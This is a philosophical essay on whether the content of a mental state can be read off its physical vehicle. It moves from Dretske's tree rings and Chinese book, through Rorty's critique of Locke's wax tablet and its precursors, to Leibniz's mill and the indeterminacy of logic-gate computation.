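# Can the content of a mental state be read off its internal vehicle? Inspection, representation and the critique of modelling knowing on seeing

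## What a vehicle and its content are, and what reading one off the other would mean

In the philosophy of mind, the vehicle of a mental state is the physical or computational state that carries its content, such as a pattern of firing in nerve cells. The content is how the state represents things as being, for example that it is raining or that there is an apple in the bowl. Reading the content off the vehicle would mean learning it by examining the vehicle closely enough, and philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. The question bears on epistemology because the American philosopher Richard Rorty argued that the field went wrong when it modelled knowing on seeing. It also arises in practice when neuroscientists record brain activity and try to work out what it represents, and when computer scientists do the same with artificial neural networks, whose internal states they can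 record completely.

### A page and a tree trunk

In *Experience as Representation*, the philosopher Fred Dretske says that a story's vehicle, the marks on the page, is in the book but its content is not, which is why a book can contain a story about dragons without containing any dragons. He then imagines looking into a Chinese book. He can see the characters clearly but does not know the language, so for all he can tell the story is about coaches that turn into pumpkins. Examining the characters more closely would not help, because he needs to know how Chinese speakers use them, and that fact is not on the paper. The same marks can also have different contents. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that "barn" means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish.

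The word "content" can mislead here because it can mean the things inside an object, such as a bucket, or the information that something conveys. Many philosophers who write about the contents of perception have the second sense in mind, which *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates with the contents of a newspaper's stories.

Reading a tree trunk takes background knowledge, even though it seems easier than reading a Chinese book. In an example from Dretske's *Epistemology and Information*, twenty rings in a stump indicate that the tree is twenty years old. We can learn the age by counting only if we know that a ring forms each year. Someone who didn't know this could count the rings correctly and learn only how many there are. The rule of one ring a year is also rough. Paul Sheppard's *Ring-Growth Anomalies* shows samples in which a dark band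 appears partway through a year's growth, or in which a ring is missing from part of the trunk, so counting alone will not date them. *Tree rings*, a page from the Swiss research institute WSL, describes how researchers solve this problem by measuring the widths of the rings and comparing the sequence with sequences of known age. Some of the evidence needed to match rings to calendar years is therefore outside the trunk.

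Both examples involve a key, which is a mapping from a vehicle's states to contents (or, for the tree, to ages) that rests on evidence from outside the vehicle. A Chinese dictionary is a key, and so is the rule about rings once someone has checked it against trees of known age. Dretske makes the same point in *The Metaphysics of Information* about a novice in a laboratory who watches litmus paper change colour and still doesn't know how acidic the liquid is. The novice has the information in front of him but needs what Dretske calls a translation manual, which here means a little chemistry.

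A mapping counts as a key only if there is evidence for it. Frances Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, describes an adding machine with two mappings, one from its physical states to numerals, which are the vehicles, and another from the numerals to numbers, which are their contents. But Egan notes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that mappings are easy to construct. Someone patient enough could pair the characters of the Chinese book with English words so that it read as *Cinderella*. Nothing in how Chinese speakers use the characters would support this pairing, and nobody could learn from it what the book is about.

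### Getting things wrong

The sentences on the page can be false, unlike the rings in the trunk, and this difference matters a good deal for minds. Suppose that a forty-year-old tree has one false ring, so that its stump shows forty-one bands. If someone counts them and concludes that the tree is forty-one, only that person's conclusion is mistaken. But if someone prints the sentence "This tree is forty-one years old", the sentence itself is false, and it still means that the tree is forty-one. A state misrepresents in this second way, by having a content that does not fit what is there.

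Paul Grice, whose terminology Dretske adopts, called the relation between rings and age "natural meaning". If spots on a face mean measles in this sense, the patient has measles; if she does not have it, the spots meant something else. Egan sets tree rings and smoke apart from mental states, because mental states can misrepresent and occasionally do. Her definition of content allows for this: a state has content just in case it has a satisfaction condition, a condition under which it represents accurately and which may fail to hold. By that standard the trunk carries information but has no content in the full sense. But it still shows that an inspector needs a key even where a regular natural process links what she sees to what she wants to know.

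Reading off a content would therefore show only how things are represented, not whether they are that way. Someone who counts tree rings with a good key learns a fact about the tree. Reading a brain would be more like reading a page, from which we learn how the author represents things but not whether the author is right. Shea's example is a rat whose hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, contains cells that represent where the animal is. If they misrepresent its location, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. Whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat really is, and that seems to make no difference to how one cell drives the next. An inspector who knew the code could still learn where the cells represented the rat as being.

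### The argument against reading off

These examples suggest a short argument.

1. Inspecting a thing discloses only what the thing has in itself, such as its shape, its composition and the pattern of its activity.
2. What content a vehicle has depends on its relations to other things.
3. So inspecting a vehicle does not, on its own, disclose its content.

Examples from language support the second premise well. Dretske observes that two people who say "My sister lives in Colorado" may produce the same sounds but express different propositions, because they have different sisters. The premise is less obviously true of minds. Speakers give words their meanings by using them, but nobody assigned meanings to the events in a brain. If a brain state has content at all, it has that content without anyone interpreting it, and one might hope that it also has it without relations to anything outside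 it.

An old theory, that mental representations resemble what they represent, encourages that hope. Robert Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, traces it from the scholastics, who thought that a mind perceiving a red ball takes on the same redness and roundness as the ball, to Berkeley and Hume, who thought of ideas as images. If mental representations were pictures, an onlooker could see which part stood for the cat and which for the ball. But resemblance is a relation to something else, and an onlooker who finds a cat in a drawing relies on already knowing what cats look like. The theory also fits poorly with what is in the head. Cummins points out that neither symbols nor states of nerve cells resemble what they represent (it is hard to see what could resemble a number), and Dretske adds that the thing in the brain that represents an object as moving need not move.

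The second premise is more open to doubt for conscious states. Shea thinks that the contents of the simpler, unconscious states he studies depend partly on outside relations. But he allows that what a conscious state is like may depend only on the subject's intrinsic properties, and he mentions the more controversial idea that what the state is like determines what it represents. If both were true, the premise would fail for conscious states.

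### How much the inspector examines

Whether the first premise is as harmless as it looks depends on what "the thing" is. In state-only inspection, it is a single internal state, such as one word or one pattern of firing, examined on its own. The argument is strongest in this case. According to Shea, the same pattern of firing may represent a place when the brain processes it in one way and an episode from the animal's past when the brain processes it in another. An inspector who had only the pattern could not tell which of the two it represented.

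In whole-system inspection, the inspector examines every internal state and all the causal relations among them, but not the surroundings or the history. She can now see many of the pattern's relations to other things, including how the brain processes it, which states cause it and which movements follow. The argument against reading off content still applies if content depends on relations between the system and things outside it, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Externalists about content hold that it depends partly on surroundings, history or community, while internalists hold that what is inside the thinker fixes content, or at least one kind of it.

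Dretske, an externalist, accepts that two biologically identical organisms with different histories could represent their environments in completely different ways. If he is right, an inspector who had mapped every cell of both organisms could not tell from her maps that their representations differed in content. Internalism removes this obstacle but does not guarantee that she would succeed. Even with a complete diagram of causes and effects, she would still have to work out which contents went with it.

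The argument's conclusion concerns what inspection reveals on its own, so it does not apply to inspection with a key. Dretske writes, "You can't identify representational content by looking at the objects (vehicles) that have it." This is true of someone who looks without a key, but taken by itself it is too strong. A reader of Chinese can identify the content of a Chinese book by looking at it, and Dretske has just attributed his own failure to do so to not understanding the code.

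### Fixing a content and finding it out

Shea distinguishes the metaphysical question of what gives a representation its content from the epistemic question of how anyone can tell what that content is. Inferring "nobody can detect content by looking inside" from "content depends on outside relations" conflates the two.

What makes a banknote genuine is different from what lets someone recognise it as genuine. A note is genuine because the right press printed it with the right authority, and no feature of the paper could make up for the lack of that history. Yet a shopkeeper can usually recognise a genuine note by holding it to the light, because she knows that genuine notes have a certain watermark and that forgeries seldom do. Similarly, a content that depends on an animal's evolutionary past might occur so regularly with a certain firing pattern that a scientist who knew the connection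 could recognise the content from the pattern. She would need evidence from outside the pattern to establish the connection, but would not have to trace the animal's ancestry each time she looked.

Such a key works only where the connection holds. A perfect forgery passes the watermark test, and a key that worked for one task may fail when the brain reuses the same firing pattern for another.

If a scientist builds her key by noting which conditions in the world go along with which internal states, the key may also fail to settle what those states represent. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields talk about representation, gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a small element of a texture. Its activity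 may correlate with all three, and the correlation does not settle which of them is the content.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish the information that a state carries from the information that the system uses. A scientist may extract information from a state that the rest of the brain does not use. Shea cites a 2016 experiment by Katz and colleagues on a signal in the lateral intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain. Researchers had widely assumed that the signal was important, but when the team silenced it with a drug, behaviour did not change. Shea therefore recommends starting from what an organism does successfully, asking what it would have to keep track of to do it, and then looking for internal states that keep track of those things. This method builds a better key for matching internal states to their contents, and it draws on the animal's behaviour and surroundings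 throughout.

The opposite mistake is to assume that an inspector could see a content if something inside the subject fixed it. When we look into someone's head, Dretske writes, we find electrical and chemical events in grey tissue, while that person sees an orange pumpkin. Even if those events alone made the experience one of a pumpkin, someone who did not know which events go with which experiences would learn nothing about pumpkins by looking at the events.

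### What might fix a content

Philosophers have proposed several answers to the metaphysical question. Information-based accounts start from causes or correlations. In Egan's rough statement, an internal state means *cat* if the presence of a cat causes it and certain further conditions hold. Those conditions allow for error, since a large rat on a dark night may cause the state too. Teleological accounts appeal to biological function, so the state means *cat* if it has the natural function of indicating cats, whatever causes it on a particular night. Structural accounts treat representations like maps, so a set of internal states represents a domain when the relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. On functional-role accounts, a state's content comes from its place among the system's other states, for instance from the inferences that lead to it and away from it. Egan defends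 a pragmatic account, on which causal and other links to the world narrow down the candidate contents, and an interpreter's purposes help determine which of them the state has. The interpreter is typically a scientist who wants to explain some capacity.

The accounts differ on where an inspector would have to look. If a content is fixed by functional role within the system's boundary, inspecting the whole system could reveal everything that fixes it. Shea judges, however, that accounts of this kind have had little success, except perhaps with logical terms such as "and". A structural correspondence has one side inside the system, but Egan warns that a given set of internal states is likely to share its structure with any number of external conditions, so the internal side does not determine what it corresponds to. To learn about outside causes or evolutionary history, the inspector has to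 look outside the system. If Egan's pragmatic account is right, the inspector must also find out what the interpreter is trying to explain, because two scientists with different aims may reasonably assign different contents to the same state.

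## Locke's wax tablet and the charge that epistemology models knowing on seeing

In the examples so far, the inspector has stood outside the system she examines. Many philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries described the mind itself as an inspector, which looks at its own ideas and learns about the world from them. If they were right, each of us constantly reads contents off inner vehicles. Rorty attacked this picture in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) treats as the centrepiece of his critique of modern philosophy. One of his main targets is John Locke, who in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) compared the mind to a surface on which objects leave marks.

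### The dent and the eye

Locke uses several images for this surface. He begins his account of where ideas come from by supposing that the mind is white paper with nothing written on it. Later, he uses wax to explain why some ideas are obscure. Wax that is too cold and hard will not take the impression of a seal, wax that is too soft will not keep it, and even good wax takes only a faint print from a seal pressed too lightly. He thinks our senses and memories can fail in much the same ways.

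The hollow that a seal leaves in wax carries information about the seal, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the wax makes no judgement about the seal.

Rorty's reading of Locke (pp. 139–148) depends on this gap. An object acts on the sense organs, and the effect travels inwards and dents the inner tablet. The dent has a cause and a shape, but nobody has yet judged anything, so there is nothing yet that could be true or false. Before there can be a judgement that something round is nearby, somebody has to notice the dent and take it as a sign of something round. Rorty therefore adds to the picture an inner eye that observes the tablet. But then, he says, the eye does all the knowing. The tablet only gives it something to look at, and we still have no account of how the eye knows anything, which is what we wanted to explain.

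Rorty thinks Locke missed this because he left the metaphor vague enough to hide it. Denting a real wax tablet and noticing the dent are obviously two events, but they are easier to treat as one when the tablet is immaterial, and Locke sometimes does so. When he argues against innate principles, he says that imprinting something on the mind without the mind's perceiving it is "hardly intelligible". In his chapter on perception, however, he keeps bodily impressions and noticing apart. A man absorbed in thought may fail to hear a sound although it strikes his ear in the usual way, and Locke concludes that the man has no perception of it. Locke never explains why a mark on the mind, unlike one on the body, apparently cannot go unnoticed.

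### Causes of a belief and reasons for it

Rorty accuses Locke of two confusions. One is between explaining how someone came to hold a belief and justifying it. Suppose a drug makes a man believe his neighbour is in Lisbon. The drug explains his belief but gives him no reason to hold it. A postcard from the neighbour might explain the belief equally well and would also be evidence that she is there.

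A passage in Book IV of the *Essay* closely fits Rorty's charge, because Locke answers a question about what entitles us to rely on our ideas by explaining where they come from. He asks how the mind, if it perceives nothing but its own ideas, can know that they agree with things. For simple ideas, such as those of whiteness and bitterness, he answers that the mind cannot make them for itself, so things must produce them by acting on the mind in a natural way, as God intended. The idea of bitterness therefore corresponds to a power in the object to produce that idea, and this is all the conformity it needs.

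Rorty takes his diagnosis from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Describing the state's causes does not do this. Even so, "confusion" may be too harsh a word for what Locke does in this passage. He argues that ideas with this kind of origin will correspond to the powers that produce them. The information-based accounts of content described earlier start from much the same thought. Epistemologists still dispute whether facts about causes can also help to justify a belief.

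### Knowing of and knowing that

The other confusion is between knowing of an object, in the sense of being acquainted with it, and knowing that a proposition is true. Rorty claims that Locke and his contemporaries thought of knowledge as having something in mind, rather than as a relation between a person and a proposition.

Rorty illustrates the difference with the ideas of a frog and of greenness. Someone could have both ideas at once without judging that frogs are usually green, since she might be wondering whether they are, or denying it. Rorty also borrows a related point about time from Kant. If I hear one stroke of a bell and then another, I have had two successive experiences, but not yet an experience of their succession. For that I must relate the second stroke to the first. In both cases, putting more items in front of the mind does not produce a judgement about how they are related.

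The two confusions reinforce each other. If knowing were simply having an object before the mind, a causal account of how the object got there would look like a complete theory of knowledge. We want to know someone's reasons only when we ask what she judges to be true.

Sight makes it tempting to treat knowledge as acquaintance, because in good light a person seems to see a thing just by looking at it. Locke uses this comparison for our most certain knowledge, such as that white is not black. He says the mind perceives such a truth as the eye perceives light, merely by being turned towards it.

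Rorty uses different phrases for two related faults. He calls modelling knowing on seeing the "principal defect" of the attempt to reduce knowing that to knowing of (p. 146). In an earlier footnote, he applies the phrase "original sin of epistemology" to mirror-imagery (p. 60, note 32). A mirror reflects whatever is in front of it whether or not anyone is looking, which suggests that knowledge is an accurate copy. The image of the eye adds someone who looks at the copy. On Rorty's account, Aristotle's intellect is both mirror and eye, since in knowing something it takes on the thing's form. In the picture he traces to Descartes, the mirror and the eye are separate, and the intellect inspects inner images.

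### Others who made the charge

Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Locke and Hume, objected in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) that philosophers had no evidence for impressions on the mind. He accepted that objects make impressions on the sense organs, nerves and brain, but thought philosophers had inferred impressions on the mind by assuming that minds work as bodies do, by one thing pushing another. He also pointed out that nobody perceives images in his own brain. We do not perceive our brains at all, and would not know we had them if anatomists had not found them by dissection.

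Reid held instead that perceiving something involves a conception of it together with an immediate belief that it exists. This makes judgement part of perception, so no inner eye has to add it afterwards. The account leaves much unexplained, including how changes in the body lead to perception, which Reid thought we do not know.

In 1874 the English philosopher T. H. Green made a more detailed complaint about the tablet, in his long introduction to Hume's *Treatise*. He noticed that Locke keeps moving the surface that receives the impression, from the outer part of the body to the brain, then to the mind that perceives, and finally to the mind that reflects on its perceptions. Each time we ask who notices the mark, Locke gives us another surface further in. Green also accused the empiricists of confusing the question of what the simplest element of knowledge is with the question of what conditions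 in the human organism make it "a vehicle of knowledge". The second is a question for physiologists, and on Green's view no answer to it would settle the first.

Green pressed this point for idealist reasons. He thought a bare feeling could become an object of knowledge only when a mind related it to other things, and he argued that the relations that make up the real world depend on an eternal consciousness. His point about the receding tablet does not depend on either claim, and Rorty adopts it without the idealism.

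The American pragmatist John Dewey comes closest to the wording of the charge now associated with Rorty. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he wrote that philosophers had modelled knowing "after what was supposed to take place in the act of vision". On this account, light travels from the object to the eye and affects the viewer but not the object. Dewey called this a "spectator theory of knowledge". He traced it to the Greeks, who ranked contemplation above manual work and wanted the objects of knowledge to be fixed and complete before anyone inquired into them.

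Dewey thought that experimental science had shown this to be wrong. A chemist identifies a metal by heating it or dropping it into acid and observing what happens, so she has to change something to find out what it is. Dewey's phrase "what was supposed" matters, because actual seeing is less passive than it is in the theory he attacks. We turn our heads, walk round things and pick them up to get a better look. So one could agree with Dewey that knowers are not passive spectators and still think that seeing, properly described, is quite a good model for knowing.

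### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that positing an inner observer leads to a regress. Some of his contemporaries held that when a tilted round plate looks elliptical, the viewer is observing something that really is elliptical, which they called a sense datum. Ryle replied that observing anything involves having sensations. For example, nobody can watch a robin without having at least a glimpse of it. If having that glimpse were itself observing something, it would involve a further sensation, and observing that sensation would involve another, and so on. Ryle concluded that we have sensations but do not observe them.

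The regress begins only if we observe the inner item in the same way as we observe the robin. A defender of sense data can deny this and say that we see the robin by way of an inner item but are aware of the inner item directly. That stops the regress, but it also removes much of the reason the inner item seemed necessary. If a person can be aware of something without looking at an image of it, we need a further reason to deny that she can be aware of the robin in this way.

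None of this counts against an inspector outside the system. A neuroscientist examines a visual cortex with her own eyes and brain, and she need not look at a picture inside her own head to do so. She does need a key to what the cortical activity represents, but Ryle's argument does not show that she cannot get one.

### Sellars on the Given

One could treat a dent in the wax as a judgement without positing an inner observer, by saying that some experiences are knowledge simply because we have them. Sellars called the belief in such experiences the Myth of the Given. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued against it partly by presenting three claims that cannot all be true.

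A. If a person senses a red sense content, then she knows, without inferring it, that the content is red.

B. The ability to sense sense contents is not learned.

C. The ability to know facts of the form "this is red" is learned.

Together, A and B imply that a newborn baby can already know that something is red, which C denies. Someone who believes in the Given therefore has to drop one of the three, and Sellars describes the consequences of each choice. Dropping A means that one can sense red without knowing anything. Sensing might still be necessary for knowing, but it would no longer be a kind of knowing. Dropping B separates sense contents from itches, tickles and other feelings, which nobody supposes we learn to have. Dropping C means that we can classify things before we have learned any classifications, which the empiricists Sellars had in mind did not want to say.

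Sellars keeps C and rejects the idea that sensing is already knowing. On his view, a child who says "red" whenever she sees something red does not yet know that anything is red, and neither does a parrot that does the same. To know that, the child must also learn how "red" connects with other words and know that her saying it is a reliable sign that something red is there. In the report's terms, the sensation is a vehicle, and having it does not give a person the key to it.

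Many philosophers think this asks too much. A two-year-old seems to know that her cup is red long before she can say anything about how reliable her reports are. Following Sellars, Rorty distinguishes two senses of awareness. Babies, animals and some simple devices are aware in the sense that they respond differently to different things, but only people who can give and ask for reasons are aware in the sense that matters for knowledge. The distinction removes the contradiction but leaves a large gap between the baby and the speaker. A theory of representation that begins with rats and frogs has to find something in between, since the place-cell states Shea discusses can misrepresent even though the rat cannot justify anything.

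### Is this fair to Locke?

Rorty concedes in his notes that historians doubt parts of his story, among them Michael Frede, a historian of ancient philosophy, and John Yolton, a Locke scholar. Yolton questioned the usual view that philosophers in Locke's time took ideas to be inner objects standing between the mind and the world. On his reading, to have an idea of a tree is often just to perceive or think of the tree. If Yolton is right, Locke's talk of imprinting does not commit him to an inner object, and there is nothing for an inner eye to look at.

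The ancient evidence makes Locke's tablet look less new. According to ancient reports, the early Stoics defined an impression as an imprint on the soul, and Cleanthes compared it to the print of a seal in wax. His successor Chrysippus objected that if someone thought of a triangle and a square together, their soul would have to be both triangular and square at once. He preferred to call an impression an alteration of the soul. So philosophers were already arguing about how literally to take the wax nearly two thousand years before Locke.

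Rorty's claim about propositions is also open to question. Locke defines knowledge as the perception of the agreement or disagreement of ideas, and one of his examples, that the angles of a triangle are equal to two right angles, is a proposition. Rorty can reply that "perception" is still central to the definition, and that Locke says very little about how perceiving two ideas together becomes judging that they agree. Rorty's considered view is that Locke stood between two conceptions of knowledge, which is more plausible than the claim that nobody in the period connected knowledge with propositions.

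The argument about the dent and the eye does not depend on how we read Locke. It applies to any theory on which a person knows about the world by first knowing an inner object. The history matters more to Rorty's larger claim that the problems of epistemology come from these metaphors and that we can drop both.

### What different critics concluded

Rorty concludes that we should stop looking for a general theory of how minds represent reality. He holds that justification depends on what people can defend to one another, and that experience causes beliefs without justifying them.

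John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), accepts Sellars's attack on the Given but rejects this conclusion. He thinks that a belief can be about the world only if it is answerable to the world, so that it is correct or incorrect depending on how things are. He doubts that our beliefs could be answerable in this way if experience only caused them. His solution is that experience already involves concepts. When I look at a frog, I can see that it is green, and what I see is a reason for my belief as well as its cause.

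If McDowell is right, the trouble came from treating seeing as the reception of an image that someone then has to interpret, not from seeing itself. Rorty thinks McDowell is solving a problem we need not have. Once we have explained what causes people's beliefs and how they justify them to each other, Rorty sees no need for a further notion of answerability to the world. But this leaves out McDowell's point that a belief can be false even if everyone accepts it. For example, everyone I talk to might agree with me that the frog is green when it is brown.

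Taylor (1995), in *Overcoming Epistemology*, thinks Rorty's target was too narrow. On Taylor's reading, Rorty takes overcoming epistemology to mean giving up foundationalism, the project of a discipline that checks the credentials of every other claim to knowledge. Taylor objects that one can give up foundationalism and still keep the picture of knowledge behind it, in which knowing is correctly representing an independent reality. He traces this picture partly to the mechanistic science of the seventeenth century, which made perception look like the passive reception of impressions, and partly to Descartes's idea that we reach certainty by examining our own ideas apart from what they represent.

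Taylor's main argument bears directly on whether one can read a content off its vehicle. He says the tradition wanted ideas to point towards things in the outside world, but also wanted us to be able to identify and describe ideas without reference to that world. He argues that if a state points towards things in the world, we cannot identify and describe it without reference to the world. He thinks the empiricists hid this problem by shifting between two senses of "idea", one of which was a sort of inner object.

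We can coherently describe a firing pattern without mentioning the outside world and then say that it represents a frog, because the first description is of the vehicle and the second is of the content. Taylor's argument is weak against this combination. It is stronger against the hope that someone could find what an idea represents by attending to the idea alone. Internalists about content would resist even this part of the argument, and they can point to the "stable illusions" that Taylor himself mentions as states that seem to have both features.

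Taylor also connects the old picture of knowledge with a moral ideal, that of the free individual who stands back from the world and relies only on his own judgement. This is why he thinks it is not enough to drop foundationalism. He looks to Hegel, Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein, who he thinks showed that we could not experience a world at all if our minds were as self-enclosed as the old picture requires. Rorty admires some of the same philosophers but concludes from them that we can leave such questions alone.

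### Epistemology without a mirror

A more direct objection to Rorty is that much of epistemology never relied on the picture of the mind as a mirror. Since the 1960s, many epistemologists have asked what must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, and seems to have a good reason for it, but does not know the time. This puzzle is about a person and a proposition, and we can state it without assuming that the mind has an inner eye.

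Not everyone accepts that causes and reasons are as separate as Rorty makes them. A juror might hear excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his accent. There is a good justification for her belief, but she is not justified in holding it because the evidence did not lead her to it. So whether a person is justified in holding a belief depends partly on what caused it.

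Alvin Goldman went further in "What Is Justified Belief?", which appeared in the same year as Rorty's book. He proposed, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view Locke was right to ask how objects cause our ideas, although he would still have to show that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour replied with the case of Norman, who has reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many people feel that Norman's belief is not justified. If they are right, reliability is not enough for justification. But this is an argument within epistemology about how causes and reasons are related, and it is hard to see how giving up the metaphor of knowing as seeing could settle it.

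Tartaglia, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, an essay named after Rorty's book, argues that Rorty's final conclusion undermines his strategy. Rorty ends by denying that there is objective truth, on the ground that we can redescribe the world endlessly. But then we can presumably redescribe Locke endlessly too, and it is not clear why anyone should prefer Rorty's description of him as confused. Rorty might reply that his description is more useful for getting past certain old problems, but this would persuade only people who already wanted to get past them.

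The argument about the dent and the eye does not depend on this conclusion, because someone who believes there are objective truths about frogs and about Locke can still recognise that an unnoticed dent is not a judgement.

### Inner observers that do no harm

Rorty later limits his critique (pp. 235–256) in a way that matters for the scientific cases that follow. Some philosophers influenced by Ryle and Wittgenstein thought that the regress ruled out psychological theories in which inner mechanisms recognise patterns or consult stored rules. If a person recognises a dog because something inside her does, we seem to have explained nothing.

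Rorty replies that this is a good objection only if the inner recogniser has to do the same job as the whole person. A psychologist can posit inner observers as subroutines, which are parts of a program that carry out narrower tasks. For example, a program that sorts letters by postcode might contain one part that finds the lines of an address, another that separates the characters and a third that classifies each character. We can describe the third part as recognising a 7 without supposing that it knows what a postcode is. Its own parts can be simpler still, until we reach operations that need no recognising. The regress ends there, and the theory may then be true or false like any other.

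Sellars had already made room for such inner states in a story he called the Myth of Jones. He imagined a community whose members talk only about public things and how people behave. Then a genius named Jones suggests that his neighbours' intelligent behaviour comes from inner episodes, which he models on speech. Later he teaches them to report such episodes in themselves. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, judged that no other philosophical science fiction of its half-century had influenced epistemology and the philosophy of mind so much. The story matters for Rorty's purposes because Jones posits thoughts to explain behaviour, as a chemist might posit molecules, rather than finding them by looking inwards, and we can accept them without accepting the Given.

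Rorty treats Jerry Fodor's "internal representations" in the same way. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that perceiving and reasoning are computations over symbols in an inner code. Rorty thinks this theory escapes his critique, even though it sounds like Locke's. Fodor uses the symbols to explain how people perceive and act. They do not supply a person's reasons for her beliefs, and she need not be able to observe them. If asked why she thinks there is a frog in the pond, she will say that she saw it jump, without mentioning any state of her visual system.

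Rorty also holds that such representations do not bring back the sceptic's worry about whether our inner pictures match reality. We can still ask, in an ordinary sense, how accurate an internal representation is. An experimenter can compare what a rat's place cells represent with where the rat is, since she has access to both. The sceptic, however, imagines someone who must judge from the representations alone whether they are accurate. Nothing in Fodor's theory puts either the rat or the person in that position.

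Taylor is more critical of computer models of the mind than Rorty is. He thinks they continue the epistemological tradition, because they too explain knowledge by a relation between what is outside and the inner states that it causes, and because people place such confidence in formal operations. The disagreement is partly about what the models are for. Rorty has no philosophical objection to a theorist who says that an inner code explains how we recognise frogs, though she needs evidence for it. If she claims that examining the code by itself would tell us what our thoughts are about, she assumes that the code has content on its own, and on Taylor's view no state could have content in isolation from the world.

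## A calculating machine opened up, and why its parts do not say what it computes

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and perceive. He enlarges it, keeping its proportions, until a person could walk into it as they would a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that push one another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

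### What the visitor does not find

Part of what the visitor to Leibniz's mill fails to find is representation, conscious or not. Three sections before the mill, Leibniz describes a perception as a passing state that represents many things within a single, undivided thing. He distinguishes perception from consciousness, which he calls apperception, and thinks some souls perceive without it. The passage can look like an argument about consciousness because a tour of the wheels also seems to leave out what it feels like to see red.

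In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz says that even if we could see the smallest parts of bodies, we would no more find the origin of perception there than we do in a watch, whose parts are all visible. He adds that an image in a mirror comes closer to thought than anything else we can see, but that its accuracy does not make the mirror perceive anything.

Leibniz does not say in section 17 why a machine could not perceive. In *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Lodge compares several answers. One is that we cannot conceive how shapes, sizes and motions could add up to a perception. But Leibniz himself warned that being unable to conceive of something does not prove it impossible unless we can show where it conflicts with reason. Lodge thinks the conflict in section 17 probably concerns unity, since a perception needs an undivided subject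 and a machine always has parts. Elsewhere Leibniz argues that perceiving is a kind of action and that mere matter is passive. Both arguments rest on his views about matter, and the visitor's tour of the machine adds no evidence for those views.

In the 1670s, Leibniz had designed a calculating machine that could multiply. If we enlarged it and walked inside, we would see drums and cogs pushing one another but no numerical products, even though the machine multiplies. We should likewise expect a visitor to the mill to see no content among its parts, whether or not they have any, so the mill gives us no reason to deny that they do. It suggests instead that the visitor needs a key to what the parts represent.

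Leibniz could reply that a calculating machine deals with numbers only because people use it to do so. This may well be right, but then the facts that make it a calculator include facts about its users, which the visitor would not find inside it either.

### Rorty on multiplication

Rorty discusses a case of this sort in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (pp. 237–239), while defending psychologists who posit inner mechanisms. He considers it evident that looking into a brain could not teach someone what multiplication is, but he doubts that someone who already knows multiplication could never see in a brain that a certain sum is being done.

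The evident claim is about acquiring a concept, whereas the dubious one is about recognising an instance of something we already understand, as a chemist does when testing for acid with litmus paper. A scientist who understood multiplication might find, after many trials, that one pattern of activity accompanies 17 × 3 and another accompanies 17 × 4. She could then tell from a new recording which multiplication the person was doing. Someone who had never heard of multiplication could not do this, but that is no evidence that the scientist would fail.

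Even the evident claim needs a small qualification, because someone who could add and read numerals might pick up the idea of multiplication by watching a machine add three fours together and display 12. But she would be relying on her knowledge of what the numerals mean, which she did not get from the machine.

Rorty does not claim that anyone could recognise a calculation in a brain. A scientist would need to know that the brain was multiplying and not performing some other operation that produces the same physical changes. Understanding both operations may not help her tell them apart, as a much simpler device than a brain shows.

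### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more voltages as inputs and produces a voltage as output. Engineers usually divide the voltages into high and low and label one of them 1 and the other 0. An AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. An OR gate gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate that works with two voltage ranges, "high" (1.0 to 1.5 volts) and "low" (0.2 to 0.7 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high. The table shows its complete behaviour, first in voltages and then under the two ways of labelling them.

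| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| | | | **AND** | **OR** |

An inspector with a voltmeter can fill in the first three columns, trace every wire in the gate and work out why it behaves as it does. She cannot determine from this whether to use the fourth column or the fifth, because the wiring and the voltages are the same for both. The gate need not be specially built. Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, point out that people can use a conventional AND gate just as well to compute OR.

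Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation. It does not affect every gate. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it computes NOT whichever voltage we call 1. But functions with this property make up a smaller share of the total as the number of inputs grows. They are 4 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five inputs. Fresco and colleagues use this result to argue that indeterminacy is not peculiar to small circuits. The count treats all possible functions alike, though, so we cannot infer from it how many of the functions that brains compute are open to two readings.

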